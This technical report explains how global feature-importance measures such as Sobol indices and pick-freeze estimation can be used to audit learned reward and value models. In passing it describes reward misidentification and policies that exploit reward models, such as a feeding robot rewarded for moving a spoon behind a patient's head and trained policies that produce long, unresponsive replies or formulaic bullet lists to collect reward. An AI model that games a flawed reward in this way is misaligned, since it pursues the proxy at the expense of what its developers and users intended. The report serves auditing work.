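# Distributional feature-importance measures for learned reward and value models

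## Reward models, value models and what feature importance measures

Distributional feature-importance measures are statistics for how much each input of a model contributes to variation in its output. Some measure variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, while others compare whole distributions of outputs. Engineers and statisticians developed most of them for computer simulations of physical systems, but the same mathematics applies to two kinds of learned model used to guide the training of AI systems. Reward models score behaviour, and value models predict how much reward is still to come. An auditor might use these measures to investigate whether a reward model responds to the accuracy of an answer or merely to its length.

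### How the two models learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour toward actions that bring more of it. A programmer can write down the reward for a board game, but nobody can do so for "give a helpful answer", so developers fit a model to human judgments and use its scores as the reward. Usually, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Wu (2025) surveys these methods for language models in *Sailing by the Stars*, treating the score as a proxy for human judgment and noting that developers increasingly let other language models make the comparisons because human judgments are expensive to collect.

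The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the comparisons to the scores. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Suppose the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the judge will choose the first response with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the judge chose the first response and 1.31 if the judge chose the second. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.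 The model that produces the scores is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number.

Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Because the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either. A score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. A worse problem for an auditor is that the comparisons may not have determined some of the variation in scores between prompts.

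In robotics, the judge compares trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The score of a trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps.

A value model looks further ahead. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards that will follow, and a value model predicts it for an agent that follows a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). In symbols,

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \;\middle|\; s_t\right],$$

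where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $r_k$ the reward at time $k$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the return is $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 2 = 2.62$. Work on language models often sets $\gamma$ to 1. To train the model, developers typically run the policy, record the rewards, and fit the predictions to the returns by regression. When the policy changes, as Lambert notes, the targets change with it.

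A feature can be important to the value model and irrelevant to the reward model even when neither model is faulty. For example, if a delivery robot earns a reward for each parcel, its battery charge has no effect on the reward at the present step but a large effect on the return, because a robot with a flat battery delivers nothing further. The charge may stop being important to the value model once the policy has learned to recharge in time.

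### Why anyone would audit them

The usual check on a reward model is its held-out accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the item the judge preferred, measured on comparisons not used in training. A model can do very well on this check and still reward something nobody intended.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons. They derived the preferences from a true reward they had defined, so they could see where the learned reward went wrong. Held-out accuracy lay between 92.8% and 97.6%. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The learned reward for this task had an accuracy of 97.6%, but policies trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for policies trained on the true reward. The learned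 reward depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two quantities shrink together. Past the mouth, the signed distance keeps falling, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon travels behind the patient's head. The learned reward scored the policy trained on it well above the policy trained on the true reward (277 against 124), so the optimiser did not cause the failure.

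These small simulations use synthetic preferences, so they provide little evidence about how common the fault is elsewhere. But one case is enough to show that held-out accuracy cannot rule it out. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore also calls for checks of calibration and downstream behaviour.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give two reasons for examining the reward model directly instead of just training a policy and watching it. When a policy misbehaves, it is often unclear whether the reward model is wrong or the policy failed to learn from a good one. It is also better to find a fault before training, and certainly before deployment. Their example of such a fault involves a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the human driver brakes. A learner that watches the driver comes to reward braking when the indicator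 is on. As long as the indicator works, braking for a pedestrian and braking for the light look the same in the data.

### Features, distributions and two kinds of importance

A feature is a named input quantity. For a robot, it may be a coordinate of the state, such as the distance from spoon to mouth. For text, the raw input is a long string of word fragments, so the auditor has to choose properties to measure, such as length, the number of bullet points, or whether the text contains an apology.

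When a reward model scores a large collection of responses, those that are 200 words long will get different scores because they differ in other ways. The distribution of their scores is the conditional output distribution given a length of 200 words, and every other length has its own distribution. If these distributions are all the same, length on its own carries no information about the score. Otherwise, an importance measure quantifies how much information it carries.

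That number depends on where the collection came from. The reference distribution is the distribution of inputs over which the measure averages, such as one chatbot's responses to one month of user prompts. If this chatbot always writes about 200 words, length will appear unimportant, no matter how much an essay's length would change the reward model's score. For the feeding robot, the signed distance and the absolute distance carry identical information whenever the spoon is in front of the face, so an auditor cannot learn from any average over those states which of them the reward model uses. The auditor can distinguish them only if the reference distribution includes states in which the spoon is behind the head, and the training data contained almost none of these.

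Importance can also concern a single input. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) distinguish local importance, which explains one prediction, such as each feature's role in one patient's diagnosis, from global importance, which describes a feature's role across an entire dataset. They observed that most research at the time had focused on local importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for single predictions, makes the same distinction and places global measures one level above its scope.

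Local and global importance can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a reward model's score rises with length up to 300 words and then stays flat. Adding a sentence to a 500-word response, or removing one, doesn't change its score, so the local importance of length is zero. Averaged over responses of all lengths, length may still be the most important feature. Someone disputing the score of a particular response needs the local measure. The rest of this report covers global measures, which describe what a reward model rewards in general.

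### When the average hides the effect

Suppose two teachers share the marking of an exam, and both give 70 points on average. The first gives either 68 or 72, and the second gives either 50 or 90, with each mark equally likely. Which teacher marks the paper still matters to a student, even though the averages are equal.

Three pieces of standard probability make this precise. Write $Y$ for the output (the mark, or a model's score) and $X$ for a feature (the teacher). The variance of $Y$ is its average squared distance from its mean:

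$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2\big].$$

The conditional expectation is the average output among cases that share a value $x$ of the feature, so it takes one value per teacher:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x].$$

The law of total variance splits the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

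The first part is the variance of the group averages. The second is the average variance within the groups, which remains when one knows only $X$. Dividing the first part by the total gives the share of the variance that the feature accounts for on its own.

For the two teachers, the variances inside the groups are 4 and 400, with an average of 202. The group averages are both 70, so their variance is 0, the total is 202, and the teacher accounts for none of it. If the second teacher becomes more generous and gives 60 or 100, the group averages are 70 and 80, their variance is 25, and the total rises to 227. The teacher's share is then 25/227, about 11%. The measure now reflects the difference in generosity but still assigns nothing to the much larger difference in spread.

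Some of what it misses can be recovered with variance alone. In the example with equal averages, if each teacher gives the higher mark to strong essays and the lower mark to weak ones, a strong essay gets 72 from one teacher and 90 from the other. An index that takes the teacher and the quality of the essay together will detect this difference, but only if quality has been measured.

In *MMD-based Variable Importance for Distributional Random Forest*, Bénard, Näf and Josse (2023) give an example in which the output is drawn from a normal distribution. One feature raises the distribution's mean by 0.8, and another doubles its standard deviation from 1 to 2 without changing the mean. Measures based on the conditional mean cannot detect the second feature. Their proposed measure compares whole distributions, and it gave the second feature an importance of 0.76 and the first 0.21.

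The example applies to text even when the reward model is an ordinary one that always gives the same text the same score, rather than a distribution of scores. Length, bullet points and apologies together come nowhere near determining a response's score, and the remaining variation looks like noise to the auditor. A variance-based measure can miss a feature that increases or decreases this variation without changing the average score.

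### Where the measures come from

These indices come from sensitivity analysis, which Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) define in *The future of sensitivity analysis* as the study of how a system's inputs relate to and influence its outputs. The system is usually a computer simulation, say of a river basin or a nuclear plant, and the analyst wants to know which uncertain inputs drive the result. Here too, the analysis can be local, examining the neighbourhood of one setting of the inputs, or global, varying all inputs together over their whole range. Varying one input at a time misses effects that appear only when two inputs change jointly. Yet local methods still dominate in practically every discipline, according to Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*.

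Their timeline begins in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio for two variables with a non-linear relation. This ratio is the same share that the law of total variance gave for the two teachers. In the 1970s Cukier and co-workers computed sensitivities by Fourier analysis, a method used mainly in chemistry. In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the general scheme, now known as Sobol indices, for dividing output variance among inputs and their combinations. In 2007 Emanuele Borgonovo introduced an index that does not rely on the variance or any other single summary of the output.

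Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, describes the idea that connects the two families. For each value of a feature, one measures the distance between the output's distribution over all inputs and its distribution conditional on that value, then averages these distances over the feature's values. If the distance is the squared difference between the two means, the result is the first term in the law of total variance. If the distance depends on the full shape of the distributions, the result also reflects the second teacher's erratic marking.

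Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that methods for interpreting learned models are a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine learning researchers have redeveloped some of its tools under new names, often without credit. A learned model fits the definition because it is a function with inputs and an output, but the classical assumption about the inputs carries over less well. The analyst of a simulator typically specifies a distribution for each input and treats the inputs as independent, and Da Veiga notes that Sobol's division of the variance holds only if they are independent. The features of a text rarely are. Long answers, for example, tend to have more bullet points.

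## Choosing the output, the features and the question

An engineer who studies a simulator usually knows its inputs, the range of each input, and which output matters. The auditor of a learned reward or value model has to choose all of these, and a different choice can reverse a ranking of features.

### Three sources of spread

An importance index divides up the variation in an output, so the auditor has to decide which variation to divide. An ordinary, deterministic reward model's scores vary only because the texts vary.

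Two other kinds of spread remain even when the whole text is fixed. Some models predict a distribution of rewards for each text instead of one score. Retraining the same model with a different random seed will also change its scores somewhat.

Applying the law of total variance twice separates the three. Write $X$ for the whole input, $\theta$ for the parameters of one trained copy, and $Y$ for a score drawn from the distribution that this copy predicts. Then

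$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big)}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,\theta] \mid X)\big]}_{\text{retrained copies}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X,\theta)\big]}_{\text{predicted spread}}.$$

Suppose copy A predicts average scores of 2 and 6 for two responses, copy B predicts 4 and 8, and every prediction has a variance of 1. The responses' scores average 3 and 7 across the copies, which gives a variance of 4 across inputs. Each copy's scores lie 1 above or below these averages, which adds 1, and the variance within each prediction adds another 1. The total variance is 6, so features of the text can account for at most two thirds of it.

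This affects what an index should be divided by. Bénard and colleagues point out that dividing by the total variation suits a deterministic simulator, where the inputs explain everything. With noisy data, that would make every feature look unimportant, so they divide by the variation that the inputs jointly explain. Suppose an auditor's named features together explain 10% of the variance in scores, and removing length loses half of that. The importance of length is then 5% of the total variance, or 50% of the explained variance. An auditor should state both figures, because the choice between them affects whether the result sounds alarming or harmless.

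The spread across copies can be large even when usual checks such as held-out accuracy show little difference. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes. Among the 25 copies for a given task and size, held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, two copies with different pretraining seeds picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

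An index computed on one copy therefore describes only that copy, which is what the auditor wants if that copy will be used to train a policy. To learn what a preference dataset teaches reward models in general, the auditor needs several copies, preferably with different pretraining, because copies that shared pretraining disagreed less. Agreement between copies doesn't prove that they are sound, since Eisenstein and colleagues found long, unresponsive replies that every copy rated highly.

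### Models that predict a distribution

The simplest distribution to predict is a Gaussian, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2025) trains a model on ordinary preference pairs to output both. If two responses have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, the difference between their rewards is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$. The predicted probability that a judge prefers the first response is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over draws of this difference. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan et al., 2024) instead fits a Gaussian to each of several rated attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and combines draws from them in a weighted sum.

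A Gaussian has only one peak, so if half of readers love a response and half hate it, the Gaussian represents their views as a broad hump in the middle. The model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts evenly spaced quantiles for each attribute, which are the values below which given shares of the distribution lie. These can represent several peaks. A second network uses the prompt to set a weight for each attribute, and the model takes the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at each level. This averaging can hide a conflict between attributes. If one attribute has a reward of 0 with certainty and another has 10 with certainty, equal weights produce a reward of 5 with certainty.

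Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, don't assume that the reward distribution belongs to a fixed family of curves. Their model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, until a reward remains. Repeating the process gives a sample of rewards, from which an auditor can compute any summary. They criticise quantile models because the predicted quantiles can cross, which would put the 60th percentile below the 50th, for example. In a test on repeated human annotations, their model's distributions had more distinct peaks where annotators disagreed more. When the training data contain only comparisons, there are no rewards to learn from, so they give the preferred and rejected responses artificial targets that are 1 apart and centred on zero. The width of the predicted distribution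 then depends partly on that choice.

Value models have a distributional version too. The return is random whenever the environment or the policy is, and an ordinary value model predicts only its mean. A state that leads to a return of 0 or 8 with equal probability has the same value as one that always leads to 4. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trained a network to predict the whole distribution by assigning a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10. After a step with reward $r$, the training procedure moves each point $z$ of the next state's distribution to $r + \gamma z$, divides its probability between the nearest of the 51 returns, and fits the prediction for the current state to the result. In the video game Space Invaders, the network gave a substantial probability to a return of 0 for actions that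 would fire the laser too early and lose the game.

This representation treats all returns above 10 as equal, so a feature that matters only above 10 will appear irrelevant. Although the games in this experiment were deterministic, the predicted distributions were often close to Gaussian, which Bellemare and colleagues attribute to the way the method discretises returns. A feature's effect on the predicted spread may therefore come from the approximation rather than the game.

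With any of these models, the auditor can analyse the mean, the spread or the whole distribution. A sensible default is the quantity that training uses. If developers train a policy on the predicted mean, a feature that affects only the spread has no direct influence on the policy. However, Sun and colleagues subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward, and Dorka tests a policy trained on a risk-averse score that gives extra weight to low rewards. In both cases, a feature can change what the policy learns by widening the distribution. Explaining a value model's predictions is also a separate question from explaining the agent's performance.

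### Whether a reward is itself random

Researchers disagree about what the spread in a predicted reward means. Lou and colleagues argue that human preferences are inherently probabilistic, because people differ and the same person's preferences shift with mood and context. They conclude that a response has a distribution of rewards, which Sun and colleagues also assume. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, makes the more common assumption that each response has one fixed reward. Only the judge's choice between responses is random, with probabilities that depend on the difference between their rewards. On that assumption, uncertainty about the reward can only come from what the model has not learned, and more data would reduce it.

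This is hard to settle from choices alone. A fixed difference of 1 between two rewards gives a preference probability of 0.73. An average difference of 2, with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 2.8, gives the same probability to two decimal places. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the match can be exact. If the difference between two random rewards follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian) centred on the difference in quality, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that one reward exceeds the other. The same formula therefore describes both a judge with fixed rewards who chooses partly by chance and a judge with random rewards who always picks the larger. Comparing one response with many others gives more evidence, but the answer would still depend on the assumed shape of the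 noise.

An auditor who finds that a feature raises the average overlap between the reward distributions of different responses cannot tell whether the cause is inconsistent judgments or ignorance. Sun and colleagues measured this overlap after reversing a growing share of their training labels. It grew until half the labels were reversed, then shrank as the reversed preference became the consistent one, so it does track inconsistent judgments. But it was also higher for mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese texts from outside the training data, where the likely cause is ignorance.

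Lou and colleagues used RewardBench, a public set of response pairs for testing reward models, to compare their Gaussian model with an otherwise identical one that outputs fixed attribute scores. When training penalised the squared distance between the rating and a score drawn from the Gaussian, the Gaussian version scored higher, with 92.9 against 92.0 from one starting model and 89.9 against 88.3 from another. It scored lower than the fixed version (91.7 and 87.6) when trained by maximum likelihood, which fits the spread to the ratings. Averaged over draws, the squared-distance penalty equals the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so it pushes the predicted spread toward zero and makes the more accurate Gaussian model a worse guide to how much raters disagree.

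In an audit, how much of the noise counts as "irreducible" depends partly on what the dataset records. Disagreement between people looks random only while the judge's identity is unknown. If the dataset identifies the judge, identity can be used as a feature that explains some of the disagreement. Changes of mood will presumably stay unexplained. Without repeated annotations like those Wang and colleagues used, it seems safer to describe a predicted spread as a property of the model than as a measurement of human disagreement.

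### Features that can be set and features that can only be measured

If a model takes a state as input, the auditor can set a coordinate directly. For example, to find the reward a feeding robot's model gives for a spoon five centimetres behind the patient's head, the auditor can enter those coordinates, hold the others fixed and read the score, without running the robot. Some combinations cannot occur, such as a signed distance of −3 with an absolute distance of 5. The model will still return a number for them, but that number has no bearing on how the robot will behave.

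Text has no controls for changing one feature alone. Lengthening a 200-word answer to 300 words means adding 100 words, which may be new facts, repetition or caveats. If the new words add facts and the score rises, the cause may be the length or the facts. Rewriting is still the closest thing to setting a feature, provided the auditor specifies what the rewriter may change and checks what else changed.

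The alternative is to measure the texts without changing them. This takes little work and keeps the texts realistic, but the resulting index describes an association. If longer answers are also more detailed and nobody has measured detail, the index for length will include the effect of detail. Measuring detail as well reveals the problem but does not remove it, because the two features are dependent. The choice of features therefore limits what the audit can find, and it makes sense to include properties that ought to matter, such as factual accuracy, as well as suspicious ones.

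### Which inputs to average over

A reward model scores text from at least three populations: the responses in its preference data, those the current policy generates during training, and those users receive after deployment. The same features can rank differently by importance in each population.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for every 100 words and 2 points for a bulleted list. In the preference data, length has a standard deviation of 50 words and half the responses contain a list, independently of length. Length then contributes a variance of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the list contributes $2^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the list accounts for 80% of the variance in reward. A policy trained on this reward puts a list in 95% of its responses, and its lengths vary more, with a standard deviation of 100 words. Length now contributes 1 and the list $2^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.19$,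 so length accounts for 84%. The reward model has not changed. The list's share fell because the policy learned to collect the reward for it in almost every response, which is behaviour an auditor would want to catch.

Eisenstein and colleagues give reason to expect such shifts in practice, although they compared scores and did not rank features. During reinforcement learning on the summarisation task, they sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. Agreement declined during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the initial policy was weak. The policies' outputs also changed in ways an auditor might well measure. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for general quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer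 formats.

Preference data suit an auditor who wants to know what the model learned from its labels. The current policy's outputs show which features separate high from low rewards at this stage of training, so the auditor has to repeat the analysis as the policy changes. Deployment traffic is the right population when the reward model filters or reranks answers for users. For a value model, the choice is between the states that the current policy visits and a wider set that includes rare or dangerous ones. The extra work of computing the index on two populations is small compared with the harm of acting on results from the wrong one, and a feature whose importance drops sharply between preference data and policy outputs is worth investigating.

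### Scores from different prompts

Bradley–Terry training on comparisons within prompts leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. This does no harm when one ranks answers to the same question, but it can ruin an importance analysis that pools answers to different questions. Take two prompts, an arithmetic question and a request for an essay, with two answers each:

| Answer | Words | Score | Score, essay shifted by −10 | Centred score |
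|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, shorter | 20 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Arithmetic, longer | 40 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Essay, shorter | 300 | 6 | −4 | +0.5 |
| Essay, longer | 500 | 5 | −5 | −0.5 |

In both score columns, the shorter answer to each prompt scores 1 point higher, so the two versions have the same training loss and comparing answers to the same prompt can't distinguish them. But across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is +0.86 in the first version and −0.97 in the second. An auditor would report that the model strongly rewards long answers in the first version and short answers in the second. In both versions, 96% of the variance in scores comes from differences between the prompts, which training does not determine.

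The remedy is to subtract from each score the average score of the sampled responses to the same prompt:

$$\tilde r(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x, y_j).$$

Any constant that depends only on the prompt $x$ cancels, so both versions of the model give the values in the last column of the table. Length should also be measured relative to the other answers to the same prompt, because a cut at 100 words only separates the two prompts and now explains nothing, while being the longer answer to its prompt explains everything. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation as well is unnecessary and would lose information, since in a Bradley–Terry model a reward difference of 1 means a preference probability of 0.73 on every prompt.

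Centring requires several responses per prompt. With only two, the centred scores are equal and opposite, and their variance is on average half the true variance within prompts. With $n$ responses the factor is $(n-1)/n$, so 16 responses give a variance about 6% too low. Centring also removes any average effect of the prompt. The prompt's topic will have no importance on its own, though it may still change how much length matters. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot show whether the model gives low scores to every answer on some topic. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering the policy. Shifting all the rewards for one prompt by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged, so average rewards cannot show which prompts are harder unless the prompts share an anchor.

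Other remedies give the rewards a reference point. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) counts a response as good if its reward exceeds a reference value for that prompt, and one could subtract this value instead of the average. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. If judges can make such comparisons sensibly, collecting them would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. Models trained on ratings of individual responses do not have the problem, because ratings fix the level of the reward as well as the differences between responses.

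The free constants also distort the spread across retrained copies. The two score columns in the table could belong to two copies that agree on every comparison yet differ by 10 on the essay. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues train with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the sum toward zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the penalty and describes it as crucial and often overlooked, because the standard deviation across copies would otherwise be needlessly large. An auditor who receives copies trained without it can centre each copy's scores by prompt before comparing them.

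### A small sufficient set or a full ranking

Bénard and colleagues distinguish two aims of an importance analysis. One is to find a small set of features that predicts the output as accurately as possible. The other is to detect and rank every influential feature for further study. The two aims lead to much the same list when features are independent, but can lead to very different lists when features overlap.

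Suppose an auditor measures the word count, character count and politeness of each response, and together these explain 70% of the variance in a reward model's scores. Word count and character count are near-duplicates, so either one explains the same 50%, and politeness explains a separate 20%. If the auditor removes only one of the length measures and refits, the explained variance stays at 70%. Removing only politeness lowers it to 50%. Politeness is therefore the only feature that matters by this test, but if the auditor discards both length measures because each has an importance of zero, the explained variance falls to 20%.

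If the auditor wants a small sufficient set of features, the zeros are correct as long as the auditor removes one feature at a time and recomputes after each removal. This leaves politeness and one of the two length measures, no matter which, and would be enough to predict the reward model's scores from few features. For a full ranking, both length measures belong above politeness. Bénard and colleagues recommend ranking with Shapley effects, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. Here, Shapley effects give each length measure 25 points and politeness 20.

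An auditor looking for faults in a reward model usually needs the full ranking. For the feeding robot, a small sufficient set would have kept either the signed or the absolute distance, more or less at random. With a ranking that includes both, the auditor would at least know there are two candidates to test.

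## Attributing variance with Sobol indices

Once the auditor has chosen an output, a set of features and a reference distribution, Sobol indices divide the output's variance among the features and their combinations. This requires the features to be independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the values of the others.

### Splitting a score into separate effects

Suppose a reward model's score depends only on whether an answer is correct and whether its tone is confident. Half the answers are correct, half are confident, and the two are independent:

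| | Confident | Hesitant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The functional ANOVA decomposition (short for analysis of variance) writes the output as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus an effect for each pair, and so on up to all $d$ features together:

$$Y = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(X_j,X_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(X_1,\dots,X_d).$$

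The constant is the overall mean, $f_0 = \mathbb{E}[Y]$. The effect of one feature is the mean given that feature, minus the constant, $f_j = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j] - f_0$. The effect of a pair is the mean given both features, minus their individual effects and the constant, $f_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, X_k] - f_j - f_k - f_0$.

In the example, the constant is 2. A correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, while tone adds nothing on average. The combination of the two adds 1 when the tone suits the answer (confident and correct, or hesitant and wrong) and subtracts 1 when it does not. The score is therefore $2 + X_1 + X_1X_2$, where $X_1$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $X_2$ is +1 for a confident tone and −1 for a hesitant one.

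When the features are independent, these effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) derive this in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* by squaring both sides and taking expectations, where the products of different effects average to zero. Here correctness contributes 1, tone 0 and the pair 1, for a total variance of 2.

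### First-order and total indices

A model with 10 features has 1,023 such effects, 45 of them for pairs, as Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) point out in their paper on the software package *sensobol*. Analysts therefore usually compute just two numbers per feature. Writing $X_{-j}$ for all the features except $j$, they are

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-j})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

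The first-order index $S_j$ is the share of the variance removed by learning feature $j$ alone. The total index $T_j$ is the share that remains after learning every feature except $j$. It equals the feature's own effect plus every interaction that involves it, so $T_j - S_j$ is the share due to those interactions.

Correctness has a first-order index of 0.5 and a total index of 1, while tone has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5. An auditor who computed only first-order indices would conclude that the model ignores tone, even though changing the tone moves every score by 2 points. The auditor can safely discard a feature only if its total index is near zero. Da Veiga notes that one can then freeze the feature at a default value. An interaction counts toward the total index of each feature in it, so total indices can add up to more than 1 (here 1.5) and are not shares of the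 variance.

Real preference data contain features that look negligible one at a time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports correlations with human preference of about 0.017 for sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers, but finds that combining such features helped a model separate close cases. This improvement doesn't reveal which features interact, though total Sobol indices would at least narrow down the candidates.

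The gap between the two indices also depends on the reference distribution. If 90% of the answers were correct instead of half, confidence would usually raise the reward, and the first-order index of tone would rise from 0 to 0.47 with no change to the reward model. An interaction in one population can therefore appear as a plain preference for confidence in another.

### Pick-freeze estimation

Computing $S_j$ directly from its definition requires a nested loop that fixes a value of the feature, averages the output over everything else, and repeats this for many values. The four-step pick-freeze method, which goes back to Sobol', avoids the nested loop by comparing pairs of inputs that share some of their values.

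1. Draw two independent samples of $N$ inputs from the reference distribution. Arrange them as tables $U$ and $V$, with a row for each input and a column for each feature.
2. For each feature $j$, copy $U$ and replace its column $j$ with column $j$ of $V$. Call the result $U^{(j)}$.
3. Run the model on every row of $U$, $V$ and the $d$ mixed tables, which takes $N(d+2)$ calls.
4. Estimate $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ from the outputs for $U$ and $V$, then compute

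$$\hat T_j = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(U_i)-f(U^{(j)}_i)\big]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \hat S_j = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(V_i)-f(U^{(j)}_i)\big]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

These are Jansen's 1999 estimators, one of several pairs that Puy and colleagues list. They work because half the average squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution equals its variance. Row $i$ of $U$ and row $i$ of $U^{(j)}$ agree on every feature except $j$, so the difference between their outputs reflects the variance that remains when only $j$ is unknown. Row $i$ of $V$ and row $i$ of $U^{(j)}$ agree only on $j$, so the difference between their outputs reflects the variance that remains when only $j$ is known.

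In the example, exchanging the tone column changes the tone of half the rows, and each of those rows' scores moves by 2. Half the squared difference is then 2 for those rows and 0 for the rest, which averages to 1. Dividing by the variance of 2 gives tone a total index of 0.5, as before.

Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, use the equivalent identity that the covariance between two outputs whose inputs share only feature $j$ equals $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j])$. They also note that pick-freeze does not require a smooth model. The method therefore suits learned models, whose outputs may jump.

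Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, tried the method on the function $3X_1^2 + X_2X_3 - 2X_4$, with all four inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Using $N = 5{,}000$ took 30,000 calls. For $X_2$ they correctly estimated a first-order index of 0.018 and a total index of 0.023. (Their table of exact values mistakenly gives the first-order index as 0. The average of $X_2X_3$ for a known $X_2$ is $X_2/2$, which varies.) Two software packages put the total index between 0.022 and 0.025. For the first-order index, one gave an interval from 0.011 to 0.024 and the other from −0.007 to 0.047, so even 30,000 calls can leave it unclear whether a small first-order index differs from zero.

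Samples of a few thousand rows are common, according to *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025). With 3,000 rows and 10 features, the auditor makes 36,000 calls. This is easy for a small value network but slower for a reward model built on a large language model, where a fitted surrogate can reduce the computation. Using fewer rows is risky. When Francom and Nachtsheim applied pick-freeze to a model of material strength with 10 inputs, nearly 1,000 calls, or about 80 rows, left relatively large uncertainty.

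### Why measured text features do not fit

Pick-freeze requires that the features be independent and that the model can be run on any combination of their values. An auditor can enter any coordinates into a value model that takes a state as input, but whether those coordinates are independent depends on the reference distribution. For example, battery charge and distance from the charger are unlikely to be independent in the states a delivery robot visits.

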